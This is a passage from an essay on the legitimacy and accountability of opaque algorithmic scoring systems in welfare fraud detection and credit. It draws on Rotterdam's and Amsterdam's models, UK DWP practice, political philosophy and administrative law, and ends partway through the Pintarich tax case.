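# Legitimacy and accountability when opaque scoring systems make consequential decisions

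## Scoring systems and the decisions handed to them

A scoring system is software that turns data about a person into a number or category, which an organisation uses to decide how to treat that person. Welfare agencies use scoring systems to choose whom to investigate for fraud, banks use them to grant or refuse loans, and employers use them to sort job applicants. In 2020 the United Kingdom awarded school grades this way after cancelling exams. An official or clerk used to make most of these decisions and could, in principle, explain which factor had been decisive. Delegation means letting a system's output wholly or largely determine a decision that a person or body had the power to make.

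Delegating decisions to scoring software raises old questions about power: whether the organisation has the right to decide this way, who must answer for a wrong decision, and what the person affected can demand. The answers depend a good deal on what the software computes and what officials do with the result.

### Data, score, threshold, action

Rotterdam's system is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists the model and its code. From 2017 to 2021, the city scored its welfare recipients, some 30,000 people, on how likely they were to be breaking the benefit rules. Lighthouse Reports, the investigative newsroom that analysed the model, describes it in *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*. The model used 315 items of data on each person to compute a score between 0 and 1. These items included age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers'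 impressions, including remarks on physical appearance. Officials ranked all recipients by score and sent people from the top tenth of the list to investigators, about 1,000 in an average year.

The threshold is the point on the scale beyond which something happens to a person. Rotterdam's depended on rank, and a ranked list always has a top tenth, however honest the people on it are. Amsterdam used a fixed value in Smart Check, a model it piloted on new welfare applications in 2023. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. A fixed value works only if the scores mean what the designers think they mean. More than half of the past cases in Smart Check's training data were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas the city's staff had ordinarily flagged about 7% of people.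 The pilot flagged too many applicants, and Lighthouse's analysts suspect that the threshold was too low for the real population.

The action taken in response to a score is a further, separate choice. Amsterdam's investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and in Rotterdam they reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. *Catch me if you can*, by Hauser, Greene and DeCelles, describes a gentler response in a field experiment at a US state unemployment agency. An algorithm estimated each claimant's risk of under-reporting earnings, and the experiment tested a message meant to encourage honesty. Disputes about whether a scoring system is acceptable are often about the action that follows the score.

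### Where the formula comes from, and who acts on it

In the oldest kind of system, people write the rules by hand. A municipal system in The Hague, for example, calculates how much of a welfare recipient's wages to deduct from the benefit. It follows fixed rules and does not learn, according to *Automatic verification of income on Social Security benefit*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register.

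To build a statistical model, an analyst chooses the variables and the general shape of the formula, typically a weighted sum, and then estimates the weights from past cases. Traditional credit scores mostly work like this, and the whole formula may fit on a page.

In machine learning, the computer searches past cases for a formula with far less guidance about its shape than in ordinary statistics. Rotterdam's developers started with people the city had already investigated, each labelled "fraud" or "no fraud" (the first label also covered honest mistakes). The software grew a decision tree, a sequence of up to nine questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a final value. It then grew a second tree to correct the errors of the first, and so on up to 500 trees, with no programmer writing the questions. The score is the sum of the values from all the trees, scaled to lie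 between 0 and 1. There is no sharp line between machine learning and ordinary statistics, however. Smart Check was also a machine-learned model, but it added up readable contributions from its 15 inputs.

Systems also differ in how much they leave to people. The Hague's software makes the deduction automatically and passes a file to an employee only if, for example, the data are incomplete, the case does not fit the rules or the amount exceeds €150. Amsterdam's Smart Check only advised employees, according to the city's account in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*. One employee checked whether a flagged application merited investigation, a second investigated it, and a third decided.

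Whether a scoring system decides or advises depends on which decision is in question. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scores requests for advances, the payments that tide people over until their first instalment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Officials review and decide the high-risk requests without seeing the score or knowing that a model referred them. The public record of the system, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, therefore states that it involves no automated decision-making. Yet the department's fairness assessment of the same model, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), mentions requests that go through automatically. The model advises on refusals, but software approves at least some requests. In Rotterdam, a person decided whether to cut someone's benefit, but the ranking largely determined who would be investigated.

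### One hundred thousand claimants

Suppose an agency pays benefits to 100,000 people, and 2,000 of them receive more than the rules allow. A scoring system flags 5,000 people for investigation, and 1,000 of them turn out to be overpaid.

| | Overpaid | Not overpaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 94,000 | 95,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

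Precision is the share of flagged people who are overpaid, here 1,000 out of 5,000, or 20%. Recall is the share of overpaid people whom the system catches, here 1,000 out of 2,000, or half. The other 4,000 flagged people are false positives, who go through an investigation without cause. It is true both that the system catches half of all overpaid claimants and that it is wrong about four in five of the people it flags. Overall accuracy is misleading because the system classifies 95% of claimants correctly, while an agency that flagged nobody would reach 98%.

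A model with low precision is not necessarily bad. An agency that picked 5,000 people at random would find about 100 overpaid, so the system finds ten times as many. Real systems have done worse. DWP rates its advances model as around three times as effective as random selection in 2024–25, and Rotterdam's model was only 50% more effective, according to its internal evaluation.

Precision is low in the example mainly because overpaid people are rare. Write *b* for the base rate (the share of all claimants who are overpaid, 2%), *r* for recall (50%) and *f* for the false positive rate (the share of correctly paid people whom the system flags, 4,000 out of 98,000, or about 4.1%). Then:

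precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

With these values the formula gives 20%. If the same system, with the same *r* and *f*, were used for a benefit where 20% of claimants were overpaid, precision would rise to 75%. At a base rate of 0.2% it would fall to 2.4%, or about forty needless investigations for each useful one. Actual base rates vary on roughly this scale. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) estimates overpayments in 2025–26 at 0.2% for the State Pension and 8.5% for Universal Credit. These are shares of money rather than people, so they cannot be used directly in the formula.

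A precision figure therefore means little without the rate that random selection would have produced. In 2024–25, DWP staff who reviewed selected Universal Credit claims, in a programme separate from the advances model, found 20% of them incorrect, the same rate as in the example. But the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports an error rate of 24% in a random sample of claims, so the targeting appeared to do worse than random selection. DWP responds that the sample counted errors as small as 10p, while the reviews targeted large ones. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show how much better than chance the reviews are at finding large errors.

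Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. A higher threshold would spare many of the 4,000 a needless investigation, but the agency would miss more overpayments. Mathematics can't determine how many needless investigations are worth making to detect one overpayment. By using the present threshold, the agency accepts four, whether or not anyone there has considered that ratio. How serious this is depends on what happens to the people flagged. A needless home visit is worse than a short delay, such as the median of one extra day that UK applicants wait for their money when the model flags them and an official then approves them.

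### Three sources of opacity

Any of the 4,000 might reasonably ask why the system picked them. A system is opaque when the people it affects, or even its operators, cannot find out why it gave a particular output. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in a 2016 article. *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), a post by the philosopher John Danaher on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, sets them out and adds that each needs its own remedy.

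Secrecy is the plainest form of opacity. DWP withholds the advances model's architecture, training data and scale of use from its public record, citing the law enforcement exemption in the Freedom of Information Act. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* puts the scale at around a million people a year. Danaher gives two usual reasons for secrecy, that the formula is a trade secret or that people who knew it could game it. The worry about gaming has some force against organised fraud, but it is harder to see how knowing the number of people scored would help anyone cheat.

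Because secrecy is a choice, people can relax it, for instance by giving an inspector access. The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, reports that DWP showed it classified information (IMA 2026). This satisfied the authority that nationality is not a risk factor in the model, but it could not publish the details, so the public cannot check its conclusion.

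Publishing everything would still leave the second source, a lack of technical literacy. Rotterdam released its source code, its list of variables, its performance tests and finally the model, a file that runs in the programming language R. Few welfare recipients could use such a file. Even Lighthouse's data journalists asked outside experts to interpret one of the documents, a standard graph that plots the people a model rightly flags against those it wrongly flags. One expert, the AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, read it as "essentially random guessing". Teaching more people to code might help a little, but specialists who can explain such material, including journalists, probably help more.

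Burrell's third source of opacity is the complexity of learned models, which specialists cannot follow either. Rotterdam's 500 trees contain up to 4,500 questions about 315 inputs, and each tree corrects the ones before it, so no single question explains the score. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, describes such systems as opaque even to their designers, because how they decide emerges from the interaction of code and training data. Lighthouse's analysts had to find out what the gender variable did by making two copies of the data, setting everyone to male in one and female in the other, and comparing the scores. Danaher thinks the only way to remove this kind of opacity is to build the system differently.

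A scoring system can do harm even when its formula is readable. Amsterdam built its system with 15 documented inputs and a model type chosen for its clarity. In the pilot, investigations increased, the chance that a flagged application deserved one barely changed, and women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The city abandoned the project. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised unlawful debts by doing little more than averaging annual income.

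The crudest Dutch example is the *fraudescorekaart*, a spreadsheet that more than a hundred municipalities used over two decades to rate benefit recipients for fraud risk. Its indicators included driving a taxi and living in a poor neighbourhood. Anyone able to use a spreadsheet could have followed the calculation, but according to Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*, no scientific evidence supported the indicators or their weights, and no outside party had ever validated the system. A high score could still lead to unannounced home visits.

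### Legitimacy and accountability

Officials phased out the scorecard nationally in 2020. According to internal emails that Lighthouse obtained, they did so because they worried about how it would look after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly pursued thousands of parents for fraud. Some municipalities kept using the same calculation in another program.

The episode shows the difference between two kinds of legitimacy. Normative legitimacy is the moral right to make and enforce a decision, while perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker has that right. Surveys can measure this belief, but establishing the right itself requires argument. Benefit recipients who had never heard of the scorecard could hardly object to it, and their silence did not give the municipalities the right to use it. An agency may also act within its rights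 without anyone believing that it does. Withdrawing a system because of how it looks can protect perceived legitimacy, but it does not help people who are still rated as suspects by the same calculations.

Accountability is narrower than legitimacy and easier to check for. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or organisation, has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a superior or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and need not come from the forum itself. For Bovens, consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely supplying information.

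DWP's dealings with Parliament over the advances model fit the definition, although enforcement is weak. The Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinises government spending, repeatedly raised concerns about the model's effect on vulnerable claimants and recommended that DWP share its fairness results. DWP published them in detail for the first time in July 2025. The National Audit Office took them as a sign that the model over-refers older claimants and non-UK nationals. DWP undertook to retrain the model but kept using it. Bovens observes that auditors can usually expose problems and recommend changes but not enforce them, so they rely on parliaments to apply pressure. It is unclear how much pressure this puts on DWP in practice, since by July 2026 the National Audit Office had qualified its accounts for 38 years because of fraud and error in benefit payments.

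In this model, transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because publishing information does not oblige anyone to defend it. For example, Amsterdam last changed its entry in the Algorithm Register in September 2025, two years after the pilot, and the entry still contains the claims that Smart Check picks out applications better than staff do and treats most groups more equally. The pilot confirmed neither claim. Anyone can read the entry, but that does not give them the power to make the city answer for it.

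Liability, the legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty, is one of the possible consequences in Bovens's model of accountability. It can also arise without an account being given, since an agency may settle a claim without explaining anything. Some consequences involve no liability, as when a minister loses office but owes no compensation. Blame is a judgement that somebody did wrong. A forum can hear an account and approve of it, so accountability need not lead to blame, and the public can blame an official whom no forum has questioned. Since the actor in Bovens's model may be an organisation, a department can be accountable for its scoring system even when no single employee deserves the blame.

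## What makes a delegated decision legitimate

Suppose the benefits agency with 100,000 claimants buys a much better scoring system. The new system flags 2,000 people, of whom 1,900 have been overpaid. Because it is so accurate, the agency starts suspending payments to everyone it flags. Nobody, including the developers, can find out why it flags one claimant and not another. It wrongly flags only 100 people, compared with 4,000 under the old system, but those 100 lose income, whereas the 4,000 were only investigated.

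None of the systems described so far is nearly this accurate, but the example is useful because it rules out objections based on error. Critics of Rotterdam's model can point to its errors without ever asking whether the city was entitled to rank its residents this way at all. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) argues that much of the writing on automated decisions neglects this question. The paper separates who holds power from how they exercise it and for what ends, a distinction it takes from the philosopher Seth Lazar. Accuracy and fairness concern how an organisation decides, so a claimant can accept that an agency's decisions are accurate and fair and still ask what gives it the right to make them.

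Political philosophers have grounded the right to decide in good results, fair procedure, authorisation by the people affected, and reasons that everyone can accept. An accurate but opaque score does well by some of these standards and badly by others.

### Results and procedure

The philosopher Joseph Raz's service conception grounds authority in results. Rubel, Castro and Pham explain in *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy* that, on this view, someone has authority over you if you are likely to act better on the reasons you already have by following that person's directives than by working the matter out yourself. A wildlife guide who tells a group to put the cameras away and leave has this kind of authority because the guide knows when animals are dangerous.

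The agency's officials have good reason to find overpaid claimants, and they will find more by following the score than by trusting their hunches. By Raz's test, then, the score has something like authority over the officials. It is less clear how the score serves the claimants. Catching an honest mistake early might help a claimant take only what she was due. But the 100 people wrongly flagged were due everything they received, and suspending their payments does not help them act on any reason they have. Raz's standard supports the officials' reliance on the score much better than it supports the agency's power over the people scored.

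Stone and Mittelstadt deny that competence gives someone a right to decide. Suppose you are an excellent investor, and your friend spends impulsively and likes risky shares. You would manage your friend's money better than they do, but you still have no right to manage it.

In practice, good results are also hard to establish. Rubel and colleagues discuss PredPol, software that scores places instead of people and shows police where to expect crime. After a pilot in Santa Cruz, California, burglaries in July 2011 were 27% lower than a year earlier. One month in one city cannot show that the software caused the drop, and a study of a similar system by the research organisation RAND found no statistically significant effect on crime. Officers elsewhere stayed inside the boxes marked on their maps, which slowed their response to emergencies.

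Rubel and colleagues still give results some weight. Building on the philosopher Fabienne Peter, they hold that a policy can be legitimate because it is good and people have sound reasons to believe that it is, because citizens have endorsed it, or through a mixture of the two. The stronger the evidence for the policy, the less endorsement it needs. This seems a sensible way to treat accuracy, but it requires that people be able to judge the evidence.

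Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* that legitimacy depends on both results and procedure. If only results mattered, an inquiry could mistreat its witnesses whenever that made the findings more accurate, and if only procedure mattered, a respectful process could be legitimate however disastrous its decisions. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar (2022) writes that fair procedure requires those in power to keep within defined limits and apply publicly known rules consistently. It also requires that a person facing an adverse decision be able to see the evidence and mount a defence, and that someone be able to challenge the decision-makers and ultimately replace them.

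The agency's system is consistent in the sense that the same data always produce the same score, which no team of caseworkers could promise. Danaher reports an argument by the legal scholar Tal Zarsky that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. Zarsky also suspects that some of the unease about automation comes from a majority that benefited from that bias. Danaher is more cautious, because programmers can build the same biases into the code.

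Consistency is also not enough, since a system that flagged everybody born in March would be consistent. Fair procedure requires treating people alike when they are alike in relevant respects, and outsiders can check this only indirectly when a system is opaque, as Lighthouse's analysts did with gender in Rotterdam. The agency also fails to give the 100 people a chance to defend themselves, because nobody can state the case against them.

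### Authorisation and public reasons

Companies usually base their right to make decisions about customers on consent. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that consent rarely provides that right for scoring systems. Consent has to be informed, and people often do not know that a system is scoring them. It also has to be voluntary, but someone who needs a welfare benefit has nowhere else to apply. Poor people generally have the fewest alternatives, so if legitimacy rested on consent, they would be the most likely to be subject to illegitimate systems.

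They find democratic authorisation more promising. On this view, power is objectionable because it lets some people decide for others, and democracy corrects this inequality by giving every citizen an equal say in who decides and within what limits. Legislators can authorise the use of a model without designing it, as they already do with insurance pricing. The law sets capital requirements and forbids discrimination, and insurers set premiums within those limits. No actual democracy gives citizens equal influence, so the legitimacy that authorisation confers is a matter of degree.

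The benefits agency needs fresh approval to automate its decisions, even though it already has a legal power to stop payments. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that old powers generally need no fresh approval, but they make an exception where automation brings in a new power-holder or changes the kind of power. Their example is COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in decisions about detention before trial. Its maker, Northpointe, gained influence over decisions that had belonged to the state. Lazar observes that Northpointe's chief executive could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling the engineers to prefer one definition of fairness to another. The agency has made a similar change by replacing its officials' judgment with a purchased model and a threshold, and citizens who approved the old arrangement have not thereby approved this one.

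John Rawls based legitimacy on reasons instead. Rubel and colleagues quote his principle that political power is justified when it follows a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal, may reasonably be expected to endorse. The supporting reasons must be public, drawn from common sense and uncontroversial science and independent of any religious or philosophical doctrine. In a 2018 article that Stone and Mittelstadt discuss, Reuben Binns proposed extending this to organisations that decide by algorithm. Public reasons would give a decision-maker and the person affected common ground when they disagree.

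Accuracy seems to be a public reason, since almost anyone can agree that an agency should find overpayments, and testing a model on known cases is ordinary science. Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that such reasons settle enough, because Rawls meant them for constitutional fundamentals and a scoring system raises much more particular questions. Setting the threshold on a reoffending score, for instance, means weighing the harm of jailing people who would not have reoffended against the harm of releasing people who will. Reasonable people weigh these differently, and they have no shared premise that would settle who is right. In the published version of their paper, *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2025) concede that consent and public reason can legitimate some systems, though they still consider democratic authorisation more widely applicable.

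Public reason is probably better at ruling reasons out than at choosing a threshold. For example, it rules out a fraud score designed to harass an unpopular religious group. But people can rule out a reason only if they know it influenced the decision. The agency can give a public reason for adopting its system even when nobody can tell whether the system's grounds for flagging a particular person would also count as public reasons.

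### The threat of algocracy

Danaher's 2016 argument is about this kind of ignorance. He uses "algocracy" as a neutral term for governance organised around algorithms, which structure and limit what people inside the system can do. The term does not mean that machines have seized power. Danaher sets aside worries about privacy and covert data collection, and concentrates on opacity.

The model for the argument is David Estlund's discussion of epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If good outcomes make decisions legitimate, and some people are better at identifying good outcomes, it seems to follow that those people should rule. Estlund resists the conclusion because a legitimate procedure must be justifiable to the people under it in terms they can understand, and experts may be unable to provide this. Danaher puts algorithms in the experts' place:

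1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and to comprehend them.
2. Increasing reliance on algocratic systems limits the scope for participation and comprehension.
3. Reliance on algocratic systems is therefore a threat to legitimate decision-making.

Danaher considers how much citizens must understand about software that looks for tax evaders for its use to be legitimate. He thinks it is not enough for them to know that it picks out likely evaders. They need not follow every detail, but they must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, because the state owes them this as moral equals. This standard is demanding, and many human procedures fail it too. Few taxpayers could examine how an experienced inspector chooses whom to audit. Danaher admits that citizens already defer to experts all the time, but he sees this as a compromise we should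 overcome if possible rather than cherish.

The reply does not fully defend the premise. If participation and comprehension were strictly necessary for legitimacy, hardly any modern government would be legitimate, and opaque software would be a small part of the problem. The premise is more plausible if it means that participation and comprehension contribute to legitimacy, so losing them counts against a procedure. This reading also fits Danaher's view that results and procedure both matter. But it weakens the conclusion, because good enough results might then make up for the loss, and Danaher himself speaks of a trade-off.

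The premise about the effect of algorithms is empirical. Danaher supports it by pointing to secrecy, the complexity of machine-learned models, and the way programmers build new algorithms on top of old ones until nobody can follow the whole. His example is Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns each item to wherever there is shelf space, so unrelated products lie side by side. The workers understand that the purpose is efficiency, but they cannot find anything without the software.

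Rotterdam's 500 trees fit this description well, but The Hague's fixed rules and the 15 readable inputs of Amsterdam's Smart Check do not. It also matters what a system replaces. Claimants seldom had any part in shaping caseworkers' rules of thumb, and a published formula could give them more to argue with. So the premise holds only for some systems. Danaher's stronger point may be that officials adopt a simple system because it works, then a more complex one because it works better, without ever deciding to give up understanding what they do.

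Danaher argues that even the people who write the software do not fully understand some systems, so the threat cannot come from them alone. He adds that rule by programmers would still be epistocracy.

Danaher does not recommend dismantling the systems, since an understaffed tax authority, for example, could use them to fund public services. He looks for ways to keep people involved, from human review to drugs or implants that improve cognition, but doubts that any of them is enough alone. A personal AI assistant that interprets other algorithms might make matters worse. In the mixed human-computer chess teams of the time, top players could be a handicap because they second-guessed the machine too often. Teams succeeded by deferring to the machine, and Danaher worries about that habit of deference.

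### The publicity requirement

Lazar explains more precisely what goes wrong when people cannot understand how others exercise power over them. He defines power as one-way control, in which I can shape your prospects, options and beliefs and you cannot do the same to me. Exercising it is normally permissible only if the powerful pursue justified ends, follow proper procedure and have authority from the people they govern. Lazar argues that proper procedure and authority both depend on publicity, meaning that reasonably competent members of the political community must be able to determine that the powerful are meeting these standards. They cannot do so unless the powerful can explain their decisions and the software they use to make them.

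Citizens cannot hold an agency to limits if they cannot tell when it exceeds them. Like consent, authorisation means little if the people giving it do not know what they are authorising, and they need to know how the arrangement is working in order to withdraw it.

Lazar also claims, more boldly, that power exercised in secret lacks legitimacy and authority even if it follows every other rule. Social equality consists partly in people understanding how they stand towards one another, so someone who cannot tell whether the powerful treat her as an equal does not have that equality with them. To make the same point about authority, he imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables by secret computer lottery and keeps no record. The next day, a constable orders you to pick up some litter. You cannot check the appointment, so Lazar concludes that the attempt to give the constables authority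 has failed.

One could answer that the constable has authority but can't prove it. If so, the bolder claim is false, but you still have no good reason to obey this person over any stranger in a cap. An agency is in a similar position if it cannot show that it is acting within its rights, even when it is.

For Lazar, an agency owes explanations mainly to the political community, whereas most defenders of a right to explanation think of the individual affected. The agency therefore need not explain every score, but it must be able to explain its decisions, when asked, well enough for a reasonably competent citizen to understand them. The explanation must cover which rules the system applies, what data the developers trained it on, whether a trivial change in someone's data would reverse the result, and who made each choice. There should also be a chain of authorisation leading back to the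 voters. Justifying a decision is not enough, because good reasons for it do not establish how the agency reached it or whether it had the authority to make it.

Much of this is possible even if nobody can follow the model's arithmetic. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, it was enough to show that the software averaged people's income when it should not have. The imaginary agency could likewise disclose its data, its tests and who chose the threshold. It could not show that the system flags people for the right reasons, which Lazar also wants where possible. Publicity is therefore a reason to object to the accurate, inscrutable score, but a much stronger reason to object to secrecy, which an agency can end whenever it likes.

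The worry that people will game scoring systems may justify some secrecy. Lazar accepts this and suggests explaining such systems to the public's representatives in a secure setting, as an army might explain its use of AI. DWP did something similar when it showed classified information to the Independent Monitoring Authority, but that authority protects only EU citizens. Lazar's argument seems to require similar access for people who answer to the whole electorate.

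### Objections to requiring explanations

A common objection is that human officials are opaque too, since nobody can observe a caseworker's thoughts and the reasons people give are often rationalisations after the fact. Lazar replies that institutions do not need access to an official's thoughts. She can state what procedure she followed, what evidence she used and under what authority she acted, and others can check this against the file. The reply works, but it depends on officials keeping such records. If a caseworker has acted on a hunch and written nothing down, replacing her with an opaque score loses little publicity. A scoring system should therefore be compared with the decisions the agency was actually making before.

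Better results might also be worth some loss of publicity. Most patients would choose a treatment doctors don't understand over one they do if it worked better. Lazar thinks medicine is special in three ways: randomised trials can verify that a treatment works, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient want the same thing. We can't safely assume any of this about a benefits agency looking for fraud. In the example, the agency only knows that 1,900 of the 2,000 flags were right because somebody investigated them. Once it suspends payments based on a flag alone, it stops collecting the evidence that justified its confidence, and it might not notice if the model got worse.

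Lazar allows that very important ends can sometimes override the demand for legitimacy. Recovering benefit overpayments is hardly important enough, especially since the agency could keep most of the gain by using the score to choose whom to investigate.

The agency may, however, be able to satisfy publicity by giving reasons for the system as a whole. Lazar thinks it can, provided that the stakes of the individual decision are not too high. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri 2026) suggests that an organisation that cannot explain each output could offer stable published principles on what the model is for and what it will not do, short letters of reasons when a decision has serious consequences, and a predictable way to have the decision reviewed. But Abiri also cites a stricter test from the political theorists Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari, under which a public authority must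 be able to connect the outcome to the relevant facts and the applicable rules, in a form accessible to those affected.

The two positions are compatible if they apply to different decisions. "People with this score are overpaid 95 times in 100" is an excellent reason for the agency to review their claims first, because any citizen can understand it and auditors can test it. It is a poor reason for telling one claimant that she has been overpaid, because it is about other people's claims rather than hers. System-level reasons can therefore support using an opaque score to select cases, as long as somebody then decides each case on its own facts, but they cannot support suspending payments on the flag alone.

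Volkov (2025) raises a more radical objection in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, arguing that Danaher oversimplifies. On this account, opacity makes rule illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations owed to the public. Human rulers have such obligations, but an algorithm does not seem to be bound by them in the relevant sense. Standards designed for human government therefore apply to it with less force, and critics of algocracy need a new argument.

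Volkov is considering a political system in which an algorithm oversees government. In today's scoring systems, by contrast, a human organisation buys the software, sets the threshold and stops the payments. Even if the software has no obligations to claimants, the agency keeps all of its own when it delegates a decision. Volkov's diagnosis is still useful. If opacity is bad because it leads officials to violate rights, the sensible questions about any opaque system are which rights it leads them to violate and whether the agency can respect those rights some other way.

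### What private scorers owe

A credit agency is not elected and does not claim to act for the public. Lazar distinguishes power that others exercise in our name, on our behalf and by our leave. Governments act in our name. A company acts on our behalf when it does work that a public authority might otherwise do, such as enforcing copyright law on an online platform, and it then has much the same obligations as a government. A company with ordinary market power acts merely by our leave. It must still be able to show that it is authorised to do what it does, but the full demands of fair procedure may not apply.

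Lenders and employers that use scores would mostly fall into this last group. Stone and Mittelstadt agree that in many cases the law has already legitimated their power to refuse a loan or a job, but this does not mean they may do as they please. The case for asking less of private companies depends on people being able to go elsewhere, and a borrower cannot do that when every lender uses similar scores. The credit agency is also chosen by the lender, not the borrower. Lazar also objects to relying on competition. If customers' consent to a badly run platform counts only because a well-run one is available, the bad platform's legitimacy depends on a competitor's expensive good behaviour.

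Private companies can also imitate public institutions. Meta, for example, set up an Oversight Board that reviews content decisions and publishes reasoned opinions, rather like a court. Abiri thinks that such bodies can make private decisions less arbitrary but do not justify a company's holding this power in the first place. For credit scoring, this suggests that a good complaints procedure is worth having, but that legislators should decide whether private companies may hold such power. A private scorer should have greater obligations the more important the thing it controls and the harder the scorer is to avoid. A score that decides who can rent a home should therefore carry obligations close to those of a public institution, even if a private company owns the formula.

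### Whether people accept the decision

Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean perceived legitimacy, which accuracy does not guarantee. Social media companies gave people unprecedented means to speak and organise, but the public still questioned their right to set the rules. Abiri relies on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, which indicates that people are more willing to accept decisions, even unfavourable ones, when the authority gives them a hearing and an explanation they can understand. Experiments on automated public decisions similarly indicate that human oversight, hearing rights and more detail about the process can all make such decisions seem fairer.

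Whether people value a say for its own sake is less clear. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment on this question. Participants, mostly students, earned a fixed income from a tedious task and were supposed to pay 30% of it in tax, which went to one of ten organisations. A random draw picked the recipient by default, but participants could give up some income to have a say instead, under one of three voting rules that differed in how much influence they gave individuals.

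In an experiment by Engel and his co-authors, the more influence a rule gave participants over where their tax went, the more they would pay for the rule and the more honestly they paid the tax. This is weaker support for democratic participation than it first appears, because most participants also believed, correctly, that others would choose recipients acceptable to them. The researchers concluded that participants mainly wanted a vote as a way to send the money where they wanted. No software made decisions in the experiment, so it bears on scoring systems only by analogy, but it suggests that people who are content with a system's results might not much miss having a say in it.

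Stone and Mittelstadt argue that such contentment would not give the benefits agency the right to suspend payments, because people can be wrong about whether an organisation deserves its power. The public thought well of Enron and Volkswagen until their misconduct came out. Scoring systems make such mistakes especially likely because software seems objective, its owners often keep it secret, and people stop questioning whatever they deal with every day.

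Defining legitimacy as public belief also creates a logical problem. Someone who believes that the agency is entitled to stop her neighbour's benefit presumably has reasons for believing it. If the entitlement consisted only in people believing in it, those reasons would have nothing to be about. A poll also counts everyone equally, including the many people who will never claim a benefit and so can accept the 100 wrongful suspensions without risking one themselves.

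Public opinion still matters in practice. An agency depends on cooperation, and Stone and Mittelstadt point out that campaigners can use the loss of public support to make organisations change or abandon a system. Dutch officials dropped the fraud scorecard nationally because they worried about appearances.

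## Whether the law lets software exercise an official power

Officials usually get their democratic authority from a statute, in which the legislature gives a named officer or body the power to do certain things under certain conditions. A court can set aside a decision that falls outside those limits. Whether a public agency may let a scoring system make a decision is therefore partly a question of administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their powers. Its main doctrines are much older than computers, and they mostly do not apply to banks and private employers, whose power over applicants comes from ownership and contract.

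### Power, delegation and discretion

Officials may act only within the powers the law gives them. A statute that lets an agency recover overpayments does not let it demand money from people merely because they resemble others who were overpaid. A decision based on a score can be unlawful if the score leaves out something the statute requires the official to consider, or relies on something irrelevant. A power to investigate is usually wider than a power to take money, so a score that lawfully justifies opening a file may not be a lawful ground for demanding repayment.

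An official also may not pass a power to someone else without authority to do so, because the legislature chose who should decide and knows whom to question afterwards. Courts relax this rule for large departments. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the English Court of Appeal held that civil servants may exercise a minister's powers because the minister still answers to Parliament for what they do. That reasoning does not easily extend to software. An official can use a score as one piece of evidence without delegating the decision, but one who approves whatever the score indicates has in effect passed the power to the people who built the model and set the threshold, who may work for a private company.

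A legislature can solve this problem with one provision in a statute. Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the head's own. Such a provision settles who made a decision, but the decision can still be wrong.

Where a statute leaves an official a choice, the official must exercise it. An official who applies a fixed rule and refuses to consider whether the case calls for something else is doing what lawyers call fettering a discretion. But a department may follow a rule as long as it will listen to anyone with something new to say, as the House of Lords held in *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970). A British department had power to give grants for new equipment and refused them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent millions of pounds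 on gas cylinders that each fell below the limit, and the House of Lords upheld the refusal on that principle.

A score threshold is a rule of the same kind. Amsterdam's cut-off of 0.56 would probably pass the test, since employees looked at each flagged application and could decide against investigating. A system that automatically refused a discretionary grant, with nobody available to hear why this applicant was different, would fail. The doctrine does not apply where the law itself fixes the answer. If legislation sets the exact deduction from a benefit for a given wage, software can calculate it as lawfully as a clerk can.

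### Pintarich and the automated letter

These doctrines assume there is a decision to examine. An Australian taxpayer named Pintarich found that a letter announcing an outcome might not count as a decision. He owed the Australian Taxation Office $821,762.75 in tax and about $344,000 in interest, and he had asked it to waive the interest. According to Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required*, an officer sent him a computer-generated letter in December 2014 accepting a lump sum of $839,115.43, which supposedly included the interest. The template did not let the officer change the text or the interest calculation.

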